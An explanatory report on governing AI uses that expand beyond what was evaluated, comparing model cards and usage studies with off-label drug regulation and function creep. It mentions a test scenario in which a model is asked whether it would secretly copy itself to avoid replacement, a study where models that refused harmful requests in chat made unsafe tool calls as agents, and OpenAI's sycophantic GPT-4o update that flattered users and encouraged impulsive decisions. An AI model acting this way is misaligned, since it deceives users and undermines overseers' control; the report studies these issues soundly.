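# Governing AI uses that expand beyond what was evaluated: lessons from off-label medicine and function creep

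## What does it mean to use an AI system outside the scope it was evaluated for?

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system tests whether the system behaves acceptably. Testers may put thousands of prepared questions to a chatbot and count the harmful answers, or ask experts to try to make it misbehave. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when they decide whether a system is fit for release. No evaluation covers every use, and after release people find new uses that nobody tested. An out-of-scope use is an actual use that the evaluation didn't cover, and use expansion is the growth of such uses after release. Other fields have faced versions of this problem for decades, as when doctors prescribe approved drugs for unapproved purposes or organizations use databases for jobs they weren't built for.

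### Why a test result has limits

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) describes a safety evaluation as an inference from what a system did in a test to what it will do under conditions the test did not include. The inference needs enough trials, test inputs that resemble the real ones, and good behaviour that extends beyond the particular questions asked. If a model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of requests, the chance that n independent test requests all get harmless answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that chance below 5 percent, a tester needs 299 harmless answers at a harm rate of 1 percent and about 3,000 at a rate of 0.1 percent.

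But as Kaur points out, p depends not only on the model but also on how the testers choose their requests and score the answers. Nurses asking about drug doses and teenagers asking about diets send different kinds of requests, each with its own p, so 299 clean answers to the nurses are little evidence of how well the model will answer the teenagers.

An evaluation result holds for an evaluated scope, which is the set of tasks, users, settings and permissions that the evaluation covered. Permissions are the things a system may do by itself, such as opening files, sending email or spending money. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to state the population, task, organisation and AI setup for which their findings hold, and what further evidence would extend them. How people access the model can matter too. *What Current AI Benchmarks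 Leave Unmeasured* (2026) warns that tests often run through a programming interface that most users never touch, so a good score may not describe the product they use.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving vehicle means particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced AI models typically looks at dangers that do not depend on one application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. A hospital that buys such a model may therefore find plenty of evidence about these general dangers but none about using the model on its own wards.

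### Model cards and the "out-of-scope" field

People usually look for a model's limits in its model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed these one- to two-page documents, which break down a model's test results by groups of people and by conditions. The section on intended use includes a field for "out-of-scope" uses, modelled on the warning labels on food and toys.

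"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards, which list each model's intended uses and the uses that are out of scope. The first describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its intended uses include finding smiling pictures in a collection and giving blind people details of a picture. Emotion detection is listed as out of scope because the people who labelled the training pictures recorded how faces looked and had no information about feelings. The second card describes a classifier that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. Its developers meant it to support human moderators, and the card lists fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals as out of scope.

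Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) report in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* that model cards are now the default introductory document on Hugging Face, one of the largest sites for sharing models. In the 265 documents they analysed, developers mostly described ethical problems and restricted uses, and gave little concrete advice on reducing the risks.

A weakness of the "out-of-scope" field is that it mixes uses the developer forbids with uses the developer does not vouch for. In the template from *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), developers list uses the model "is not designed for" together with potential misuse. The card for Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* puts lawbreaking under the same heading as use in languages beyond the 12 that Meta supports. Meta forbids lawbreaking, but a note allows developers to adapt the model to more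 languages on their own responsibility. The card is clearer about the evaluated scope of image understanding, which Meta tested with up to five images, so a user with eight images can tell that their use goes beyond what Meta tested.

Later proposals try to fill the gaps. *Building Trust* (2024) objects that the intended-use field covers who will use a model and for what purpose, but not how they will use it, which is where a reader would look for permissions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to name the contexts, populations and settings that their test represents poorly.

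### Intended use and evaluated use

A product's intended purpose is the use its maker declares in instructions, documents and marketing, and European Union law attaches duties to that declaration. The uses a maker intends can differ from the uses it tests, as the table shows.

| | Inside the evaluated scope | Outside the evaluated scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended use** | Finding smiling faces in a photo collection, with test results by age and gender | Describing smiles to a blind user whose friends have dark skin, with no test results by skin type |
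| **Use not intended** | Helping with a cyberattack, which developers test for and forbid | Judging job applicants' emotions from their smiles |

Both cells in the right-hand column are out-of-scope uses, regardless of what the developer intended. The upper one is easier to overlook because nobody is breaking a rule. Medicine has overlooked such uses too. Mitchell and colleagues note that drugs developed through trials only on men led to overdosing in women.

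The lower left cell covers uses that were evaluated but are forbidden. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes harmful-capability evaluations, which check whether a model has dangerous skills, such as the ability to aid a cyberattack. Developers run these tests because they do not want the model used this way, so there can be better evidence about a forbidden use than about an advertised one. A system can also be evaluated for a use and perform poorly. The smile detector's own results show that it wrongly detects smiles on older men far more often than on other groups.

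### Four ways a use expands

The most obvious way to expand an AI system's use is to give it a new task. For example, a forum might start using its toxicity classifier to rank members by the average toxicity of their comments. The classifier still only scores text, but the forum is now using those scores to judge people, and the developers' tests on comments provide no evidence about how well that works.

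An evaluation's result can change when the users change, even if the task stays the same. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to questions about health and money from three leading models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another AI model rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a user with a particular profile, written by people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. The generic ratings were about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users, who might be in debt, isolated and chronically ill, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For the least vulnerable users, the ratings held steady or rose. Including up to five facts about the user in the question at best narrowed the gap. The researchers call the study exploratory and did not formally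 validate the AI judge against human experts, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

Sometimes the task and the error rate stay the same, but errors do more harm. Suppose a tool that summarises documents drops an important detail from one document in 200. A company may accept that for meeting notes, but the same error rate would be a much more serious problem for a hospital that uses the tool on discharge letters. This is why a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, always refers to a particular context. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models with strong benchmark scores still produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

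The last kind of expansion is wider permissions. A company may begin with a model that only writes text, later let it propose actions for an employee to approve, and then let it act without approval. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested the move from chat to agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) matching requests in plain chat and with access to tools such as wire transfers or patient records. They used twenty fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as those that left out a required approval. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting.

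The low end of that range is less reassuring than it looks because the model there, Command R 7B, used a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Only the tool versions of the prompts named specific tools, so this difference in wording may account for part of the gap. Safety reminders cut the rate from 25 percent to 3 for Google's Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63 percent to 39 for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

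*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a change in the same direction in models that handle images as well as text, including proprietary ones. It attributes this partly to the original harmful request becoming less prominent as tool output accumulates. Repeating the request just before the final answer restored some refusals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give a more general reason to expect problems. A typical test describes a situation in a paragraph and asks the model what it would do. For example, the model might be told that an email says a new version will replace it tomorrow, then asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent built on the same model would find that email among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and would have far more than two options.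 They concede that whether answers to such questions predict an agent's conduct is an open empirical question. The refusal studies suggest that the prediction is unreliable for at least one important behaviour. Approval matters for a simpler reason, which is that an employee who checks each action can stop a bad one. Without that employee, the system acts on the model's mistakes.

### Three things that are easy to confuse with use expansion

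Distribution shift is a change in the inputs while the use stays the same. For example, the owner of the smile detector might replace the camera, or the pictures might get darker as the days get shorter. Mitchell and colleagues list lenses, lighting and humidity among the things that can affect a program that analyses faces. Expanding a system's use often causes distribution shift, because new users write and behave differently, but the shift can also happen without anyone deciding to change anything. Testing the system again on the new inputs is usually the right response to distribution shift. A new use also raises the question of whether the system should be doing the job at all.

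A model update changes the model while the use stays the same. The first version of the toxicity classifier performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and by the fifth version its developers had made the results far more even. An update can also make a model worse without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained existing models further to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed.

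Deliberate misuse differs from out-of-scope use in the user's aim. A fraudster who has a chatbot write scam messages intends harm, which is why Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use as a separate category. A lawyer who pastes a contract into a chatbot that its developer tested on school essays intends no harm. Developers close criminals' accounts and vet customers for their riskiest products, but these measures do little about well-meaning people who find new uses for a system. Misuse can also fall well within the evaluated scope, as the cyberattack in the table does.

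### Why general-purpose models blur the boundary

We can at least find the boundary for the smile detector, because it has only one task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developers of such a system know what goes in and what should come out. They can test it on data held back from training and count the errors, and another team can repeat the test.

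A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, such as screening job applicants, assessing loans, writing children's stories and drafting legal documents, and companies can build it into many products. Its developers have no single task to test, so they test broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues judge that the link between those abilities and performance on a real task is often tenuous. Companies that build products on the model then add their own instructions, data and further training, any of which can change its behaviour.

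It can also be unclear what counts as one use. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use case could be described as social media, translation or text prediction. Text prediction covers nearly everything the model will ever do, so almost nothing would be out of scope. A description as narrow as translating teenagers' slang from Portuguese into German on one platform would put nearly every other use out of scope. A workable description has to be specific enough to separate uses with different risks, and people can disagree about how specific that is.

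Current model cards do not settle the matter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the model as well suited to "users, developers, and enterprises", with examples ranging from coding to business processes that last several weeks. For known limitations, it refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Flash. The card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots, refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for limitations (Google DeepMind, July 2026). A reader looking for the robot model's limitations therefore has to follow two links to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, which was not made for robots.

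Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* that testing the model alone is the wrong approach because, with a few exceptions, safety depends on where and how people deploy it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of this but holds that some safety measures do belong at the level of the model. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. A model that lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon lacks it in any setting, unless someone connects it to a source that supplies the knowledge, but whether its advice on debt is safe depends on who is asking.

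### Two older versions of the problem

Off-label use means using an approved drug or device for a condition, patient group, dose or route that its approved label does not cover. American doctors prescribe propranolol, a heart drug, for stage fright, and children often receive medicines that companies tested mainly on adults. As with AI used outside its evaluated scope, the maker tests a product for stated uses and someone else then applies it to another, usually in good faith and sometimes with good reason. Doctors are generally free to make that choice, but manufacturers face restrictions on what they may advertise. Drugs and devices also have labels that show doctors the limits of the approved uses, and AI systems mostly lack such labels.

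Function creep is a gradual, contestable change in how people use a data system, beyond its original purpose. A city might install cameras that read number plates to charge drivers a toll. Some years later, the police search the records for a murder suspect, then for stolen cars, then for people with unpaid fines. Each step looks small, and the city may end up with a tracking system that nobody ever decided it should have. Even if the cameras still read plates as well as they did in the original tests, the problem is that drivers agreed to the toll, or at least tolerated it, but nobody asked them about the other uses.

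## How do the uses of deployed AI systems change?

Nobody has to approve a new use of a chatbot. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with work emails can ask it about a rash the same evening, and often only OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has a record of the new use. Most of the evidence on changing uses therefore comes from AI companies' analyses of their own records.

### From work to the rest of life

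The best-known study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), is by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted the messages into categories, and no researcher read them.

The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion.

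The topics of messages also changed between July 2024 and July 2025. Writing fell from 36 to 24 percent of messages and technical help from 12 to about 5 percent, while requests for information rose from 14 to 24 percent. Making and analysing images and other media rose from 2 to just over 7 percent, with a spike in April 2025, after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator. OpenAI released another image generator a year later, and the company's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia had become the fastest-growing use, at 7.8 percent of messages.

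A provider that adds a feature knows roughly which new uses to expect and when, so it can test for them beforehand. Providers had no such notice of the move towards personal matters, because it did not begin with a launch.

Emotional uses are a small share of ChatGPT messages but a large number of them. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 percent of messages, and games and role play at 0.4 percent. Users were sending 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, and 1.9 percent of that is about 50 million. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported similar shares in *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), with 2.9 percent of conversations being emotional or personal and less than 0.5 percent being companionship or role play. Health is a larger use. According to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get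 answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*, OpenAI counts more than 5 percent of messages as being about healthcare, and one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asks a healthcare question every week.

### Do people change, or do new people arrive?

The uses of a deployed system can change because existing users take up new tasks or because new users arrive with different needs. A curve of usage over time would look the same in either case, but the provider needs different precautions for each. New users may be more vulnerable than the people the provider had in mind, while existing users may move on to tasks that the original tests didn't cover.

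For ChatGPT, the evidence mostly points to existing users changing how they use it. Chatterji and colleagues grouped people by when they signed up and found that the non-work share of use rose within every group. The trend among the earliest users was nearly the same as among everyone else. People in each group also sent more messages over time, which the economists attribute to better models and to users gradually discovering what existing models could do.

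Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on OpenAI's records. (The two studies share a main title.) They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations between December 2022 and February 2026. For 449 of these people, they compared the first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months later. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81 percent of the 449. Newcomers can't explain the shift, because the comparison followed the same people. The participants do paid online piecework and skew young and male, so the size of the shift may not hold for other users.

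The newer use also differs in language. In India, 69 percent of expressive conversations with ChatGPT were in English, compared with 89 percent of those that asked it to carry out a task. A provider that tests mainly in English will have less evidence about expressive conversations, the kind that is growing.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found a different pattern among about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62 to 49 percent of conversations, and text generation rose from 6 to 12 percent. But individuals barely changed how they used the chatbot. The shifts across the user base were about three times as large as those within individuals, mostly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier adopters.

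These results may conflict less than they seem to. Six months is a short time compared with 20, and Bing Copilot sat next to a search engine, which probably encouraged people to keep using it for searches. The measures also differ. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, people had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. That number is cumulative, so it can't fall. Someone who asks for a poem once and then goes back to recipes counts as having permanently broadened their use, even though Hicke and Tomlinson would call that person's habits stable.

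People also take on tasks that used to be someone else's job. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, classified more than 800,000 work messages that American users in eight occupational groups sent from their personal ChatGPT accounts. Most of the messages were generic, such as requests to draft an email. Of the messages specific to an occupation, 43.5 percent concerned an occupation other than the sender's, and among human resources staff the figure was 69 percent. This is a snapshot, and it can't show how much of that work the same people would have done without AI. It does suggest that many users ask about things they are poorly placed to check. For example, a salesperson may miss a bad contract clause that a lawyer would spot.

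### What automated classification can and cannot show

Nearly all these numbers depend on a language model that reads a message and picks a label from a fixed list. OpenAI's topic list has 24 entries, and its classifier also receives up to ten earlier messages so it can interpret a request like "10 more". The method is cheap, keeps strangers from reading users' chats, and tracks known categories well over time. If the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes every month, those mistakes are unlikely to explain a fall in writing from 36 to 24 percent.

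Sorting conversations into a preset list of categories is much less reliable for uses that aren't on the list, because those conversations end up in the nearest category or in "other". Roy Chowdhury and Garimella ran a second analysis that grouped similar conversations without a preset list. They found that advice on earning money online made up nearly 6 percent of conversations in India and in Pakistan, and they found a cluster of self-reflection and emotional conversations in Brazil. They point out that OpenAI's broad category of "Practical Guidance" doesn't separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice. An evaluator would want to test those two uses quite differently.

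A single label also hides mixed purposes. One of the two researchers read 400 of the expressive conversations in full and found that nearly all of them also contained a request, as when a user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. If somebody describes a breakup and asks for help with a letter, OpenAI's classifier will probably label the message as writing. The 1.9 percent for relationships and personal reflection may therefore understate how often people talk to ChatGPT about their troubles. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's office chatbot, assigns a purpose to each conversation from one randomly chosen prompt, with three others as context. A long conversation that moves from a spreadsheet to a medical worry could therefore count as either, depending on which prompt was chosen.

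Rare uses are hard to count because even an accurate classifier can flag more false cases than real ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a classifier that caught every one of these and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the others would flag about 100 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

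Even people disagree about the right answer for some labels. Hicke and Tomlinson asked two annotators whether users had completed their tasks, and the two agreed on only 62 percent of a test sample. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. On whether the chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities, the agreement score was 0.45 among human readers and only 0.08 between the labeling model and those readers.

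The classifiers, too, were evaluated on a limited set of data. OpenAI compared their labels with human judgment on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat contains far too many heavy users and a lot of automated traffic, and does not represent typical conversations. The classifiers' agreement with human judgment on WildChat is some evidence that they work on ordinary ChatGPT messages, but it isn't a test on those messages.

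Chatterji and colleagues also left out people who gave their age as under 18, people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, and conversations that users had deleted. We can therefore learn almost nothing about teenagers from their results, which may also miss the conversations that people most wanted to keep private. Classifying chats also doesn't show what happens after they end. Chin and Richmond acknowledge that they don't know whether anyone used the answers, how good the answers were, or whether a specialist checked them.

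### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in some detail how a new use of ChatGPT went beyond what its tests covered. In early 2025, GPT-4o was the chatbot's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on 24 April, and it reached everyone by the next day. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

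OpenAI's staff watched the early reactions for two days. By Sunday they had concluded something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The next day, OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

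The update had been through OpenAI's usual checks before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
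| Conversations with expert testers | How the model comes across in practice | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but it had not yet made that research part of the launch process. Managers weighed a few testers' unease against good quantitative results and decided to launch. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision.

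By the definitions in the previous section, this was a model update, not a new use. But OpenAI also said that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier and which had not been a primary focus. Flattery does little harm when a model praises a clumsy email, but it is dangerous when the user is wondering whether to stop taking their medication. The expanded use therefore made the flattery more harmful, in conversations that the launch tests barely covered.

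OpenAI promised in May to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release. Its standard tests for the personal uses came later. When it made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025, it reported progress on emotional reliance and a drop of more than 25 percent in poor responses to mental health emergencies compared with GPT-4o, so it was evidently doing some measurement. But the standard test sets for those two subjects did not exist when the 15 August version came out. OpenAI released an improved version on 3 October. On 27 October, almost six months after acknowledging the new use, it announced that it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the baseline safety tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

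The company then ran the new tests on the August version. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version gave acceptable answers in 27 percent of the mental health cases and 51 percent of the emotional reliance cases. The October version scored 93 and 98 percent. On the older test of conversations about self-harm intent, the August version had already scored 87 percent.

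The size of the improvement is hard to judge because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The August scores were therefore bound to be low, and the company says they don't reflect ordinary traffic. OpenAI also defined the desired behaviour, trained the model towards it and built the automated graders. Outside clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations counted 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5, depending on the subject. That is still a large gain, although clinicians rating the same answers agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

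OpenAI estimated in the same announcement that 0.15 percent of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that another 0.15 percent, with some overlap, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, each figure would mean 1.2 million people a week. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that OpenAI faces lawsuits from families over suicides and other harm, and that some states have passed laws on mental health chatbots.

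### Clinicians and unapproved chatbots

People who ask ChatGPT for personal advice are mostly acting for themselves, but a doctor or pharmacist who consults a consumer chatbot is acting for a patient, who may never learn that it was used.

Fulcher (2026), in *Clinicians wouldn't 'just try' an experimental drug — so why AI?*, describes how the uses of an AI tool can change. On Fulcher's first overnight shift as a newly qualified pharmacist, an intensive care doctor who didn't want to wake the consultant called at one in the morning for advice on treatment options and doses. Both searched the guidelines and the research literature, then compared answers half an hour later. Fulcher admits that an AI research tool on a phone would be hard to resist in the same position today.

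Fulcher uses the term "shadow AI" for staff using AI tools in real clinical work without their organisation's approval. A hospital normally checks a clinical system before anyone relies on it. The checks include reviewing the safety case, assessing the risks to patients' data and making sure there is a record of who did what. A clinician who uses an AI tool on a personal phone bypasses these checks, and the hospital can't correct a pattern of bad answers if it doesn't know staff are using the tool.

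The tool is also poorly matched to the task. An experienced clinician who is asked whether a symptom is a side effect of a drug wants to know when it started, what the dose was, how well the kidneys are working and what else has changed. Fulcher argues that a chatbot tends to answer the question as asked, which can push a clinician under pressure towards an overly simple answer. Fulcher also cites a study in which ChatGPT underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of emergencies, but that study tested triage and doesn't measure how often a pharmacist would get a wrong dose.

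Fulcher works for Wolters Kluwer, which sells decision-support products to hospitals and would gain if hospitals replaced consumer chatbots with approved tools. The article gives no figure for how many clinicians use chatbots this way, so it is better evidence of how the practice arises than of how common it is.

The companies' usage studies don't show how clinicians use AI tools that their employers haven't approved. Chatterji and colleagues would label a nurse's question about a dose as work, but the label doesn't show whether the nurse's hospital had approved the tool. Chin and Richmond covered eight groups of occupations, none of them clinical, and excluded messages that they matched to healthcare work. A useful survey would have to separate approved tools from personal accounts, and decisions about patients from paperwork. It would also have to be anonymous, because respondents would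 be admitting to breaking their employer's rules.

Fulcher proposes giving staff an approved tool that is as quick to reach as the one on their phones. The UK's National Health Service has done something similar for software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Its national guidance sets out organisations' responsibilities and rules out ad hoc use.

### Agents with wider permissions

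A system's permissions can also grow while its task stays the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this, drawing on Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and on agents that other companies have built on Claude.

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can let it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave it full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent among those with around 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as trust that builds gradually. But people who go on to use a tool 750 times may have been more permissive from the start, which could explain part of the gap. Hicke and Tomlinson found a similar pattern with Bing Copilot, where future heavy users already differed from other users in their early conversations.

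Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's stop), compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That can work well for code, which people can test before they release it. It is less reassuring for an agent that sends emails or moves money, because the first mistake may do damage before the user can step in.

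The longest stretches of unsupervised work grew too. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models were only part of the reason and that users were also giving the agent longer or harder jobs. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

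Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or looking up a record) made by agents that its customers had built. Nearly half were in software engineering, but the rest included retrieving patients' medical records and trading cryptocurrency. About 73 percent appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common for complex goals (67 percent of calls) than for those of minimal complexity (87 percent). Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when none was involved, so the true share is probably lower. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests, so some of the trades may have involved no money.

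### Where there is no record

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft produced most of the evidence above. They chose which categories to use, what to exclude and when to publish, and they have a commercial interest in how the results look. Outsiders can rarely check the numbers. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), for instance, relies on Microsoft's proprietary data. The companies' commercial interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and OpenAI did publish an unflattering account of its GPT-4o update.

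OpenAI goes further than most by publishing regular statistics. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages up to September 2026. The dataset leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so it provides little evidence about the settings where people are most likely to give AI wide permissions. Researchers can download the percentages but not the conversations, so they can't see what is new within a category. They can with donated chat histories, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella showed, though 1,252 paid volunteers are a tiny sample of a product with more than a billion users.

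How people access a model also affects how much of its use the provider can see. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code. When another company builds a product on Claude, Anthropic sees separate requests that it can't reliably join into sessions, and it doesn't know whether a person reviews the result. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer sees no requests. Meta, for example, has no central record of how many people give their own copies of Llama 4 Scout more images at once than Meta tested.

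## How does medicine govern off-label use?

Drug companies can't see every use of their products either. A pharmacy records which drug a doctor prescribed, but American prescriptions don't have to give the reason. These records often can't show whether a use was off-label, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress. American law deals with the problem mainly by controlling what companies must prove before they sell a drug and what they may claim about it afterwards. Courts, insurers and state licensing boards put some limits on off-label prescribing.

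### Approval of each use

The US Congress acted against false or misleading drug labels in 1906, required drugs to be safe in 1938, and required them to be effective in 1962 through the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. The amendments followed the thalidomide disaster, in which pregnant women, mostly outside the United States, took a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, had not approved thalidomide for any use at the time, although people sometimes cite it as a warning about off-label use.

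A company that wants to sell a new drug for epilepsy has to test it in people with epilepsy and send the results to the FDA. The agency's reviewers decide whether the evidence shows that the drug is safe and effective for that use. They also approve the label, which is the full prescribing information and includes the disease, the patients, the dose and the known risks. To later sell the same drug for migraine, the company has to send the FDA a further application with evidence about migraine.

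FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) explains why the agency judges each use of a product separately. Evidence that a product works for one purpose "provides no guarantee" that it will be safe or effective for another. The agency also rejects relying only on penalties after a product is on sale, because patients would already have been harmed. A drug that does no direct harm can still hurt patients if it doesn't work and they miss out on a better treatment.

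Companies don't always apply for approval of a use that doctors have already adopted. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a disease may be too rare for sales to cover the cost of trials. Patients who can already get the drug may not want to join a trial that could give them a placebo. And once doctors widely accept a use, the manufacturer has the sales without approval. The main commercial reasons to apply are that approval brings a period of protection from competitors and allows the company to advertise the use.

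### What doctors may do

The FDA regulates drugs and their manufacturers, while the states regulate doctors. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, a licensed doctor may prescribe it for almost any other. This off-label prescribing is common, and estimates range from 12 to 38 percent of prescriptions in doctors' offices. In 2001 the Supreme Court called off-label use "accepted and necessary", according to *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. FDA*, the law firm Steptoe's commentary on a later case.

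The FDA accepts that a doctor's patient may differ from the people in the trials. It expects off-label prescribing to be most common when a disease has no proven treatment, or when a patient has tried all the approved ones. A regulator that approves a drug for a population cannot easily judge such a case. The doctor knows the patient, but may know very little about how the drug performs in that disease.

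Congress can restrict off-label use, and has done so for some products. Veterinarians may use approved drugs beyond the label only under conditions set by federal law. A separate provision restricts the distribution of human growth hormone, which some people want for bodybuilding or to slow ageing. For most human medicines, though, the FDA does not regulate how doctors use them to treat patients.

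### How the government infers intended use

The main drug statute, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, doesn't directly prohibit manufacturers from promoting off-label uses, as Steptoe points out. The government reaches almost the same result through the idea of intended use, which is the purpose for which a firm distributes its product. Suppose a company's sales representatives tell neurologists that its epilepsy drug also prevents migraine. The government's case would go roughly like this:

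1. The representatives' claims show that the company intends the drug for migraine.
2. The FDA has approved the drug only for epilepsy, so it counts as an unapproved new drug when the company sells it for migraine.
3. The label gives no adequate directions for treating migraine, which makes the drug "misbranded".
4. The company broke the law when it shipped the drug across state lines.

Under this theory, the offence is selling the drug for an unapproved purpose, and the sales talk is evidence of that purpose. A neurologist who prescribed the same pills for migraine would not have committed an offence.

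The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its label, advertisements, spoken claims and "any other relevant source", including implicit claims. The rules also cover people who speak on a company's behalf, so a company can't avoid them by paying a doctor to make the claims.

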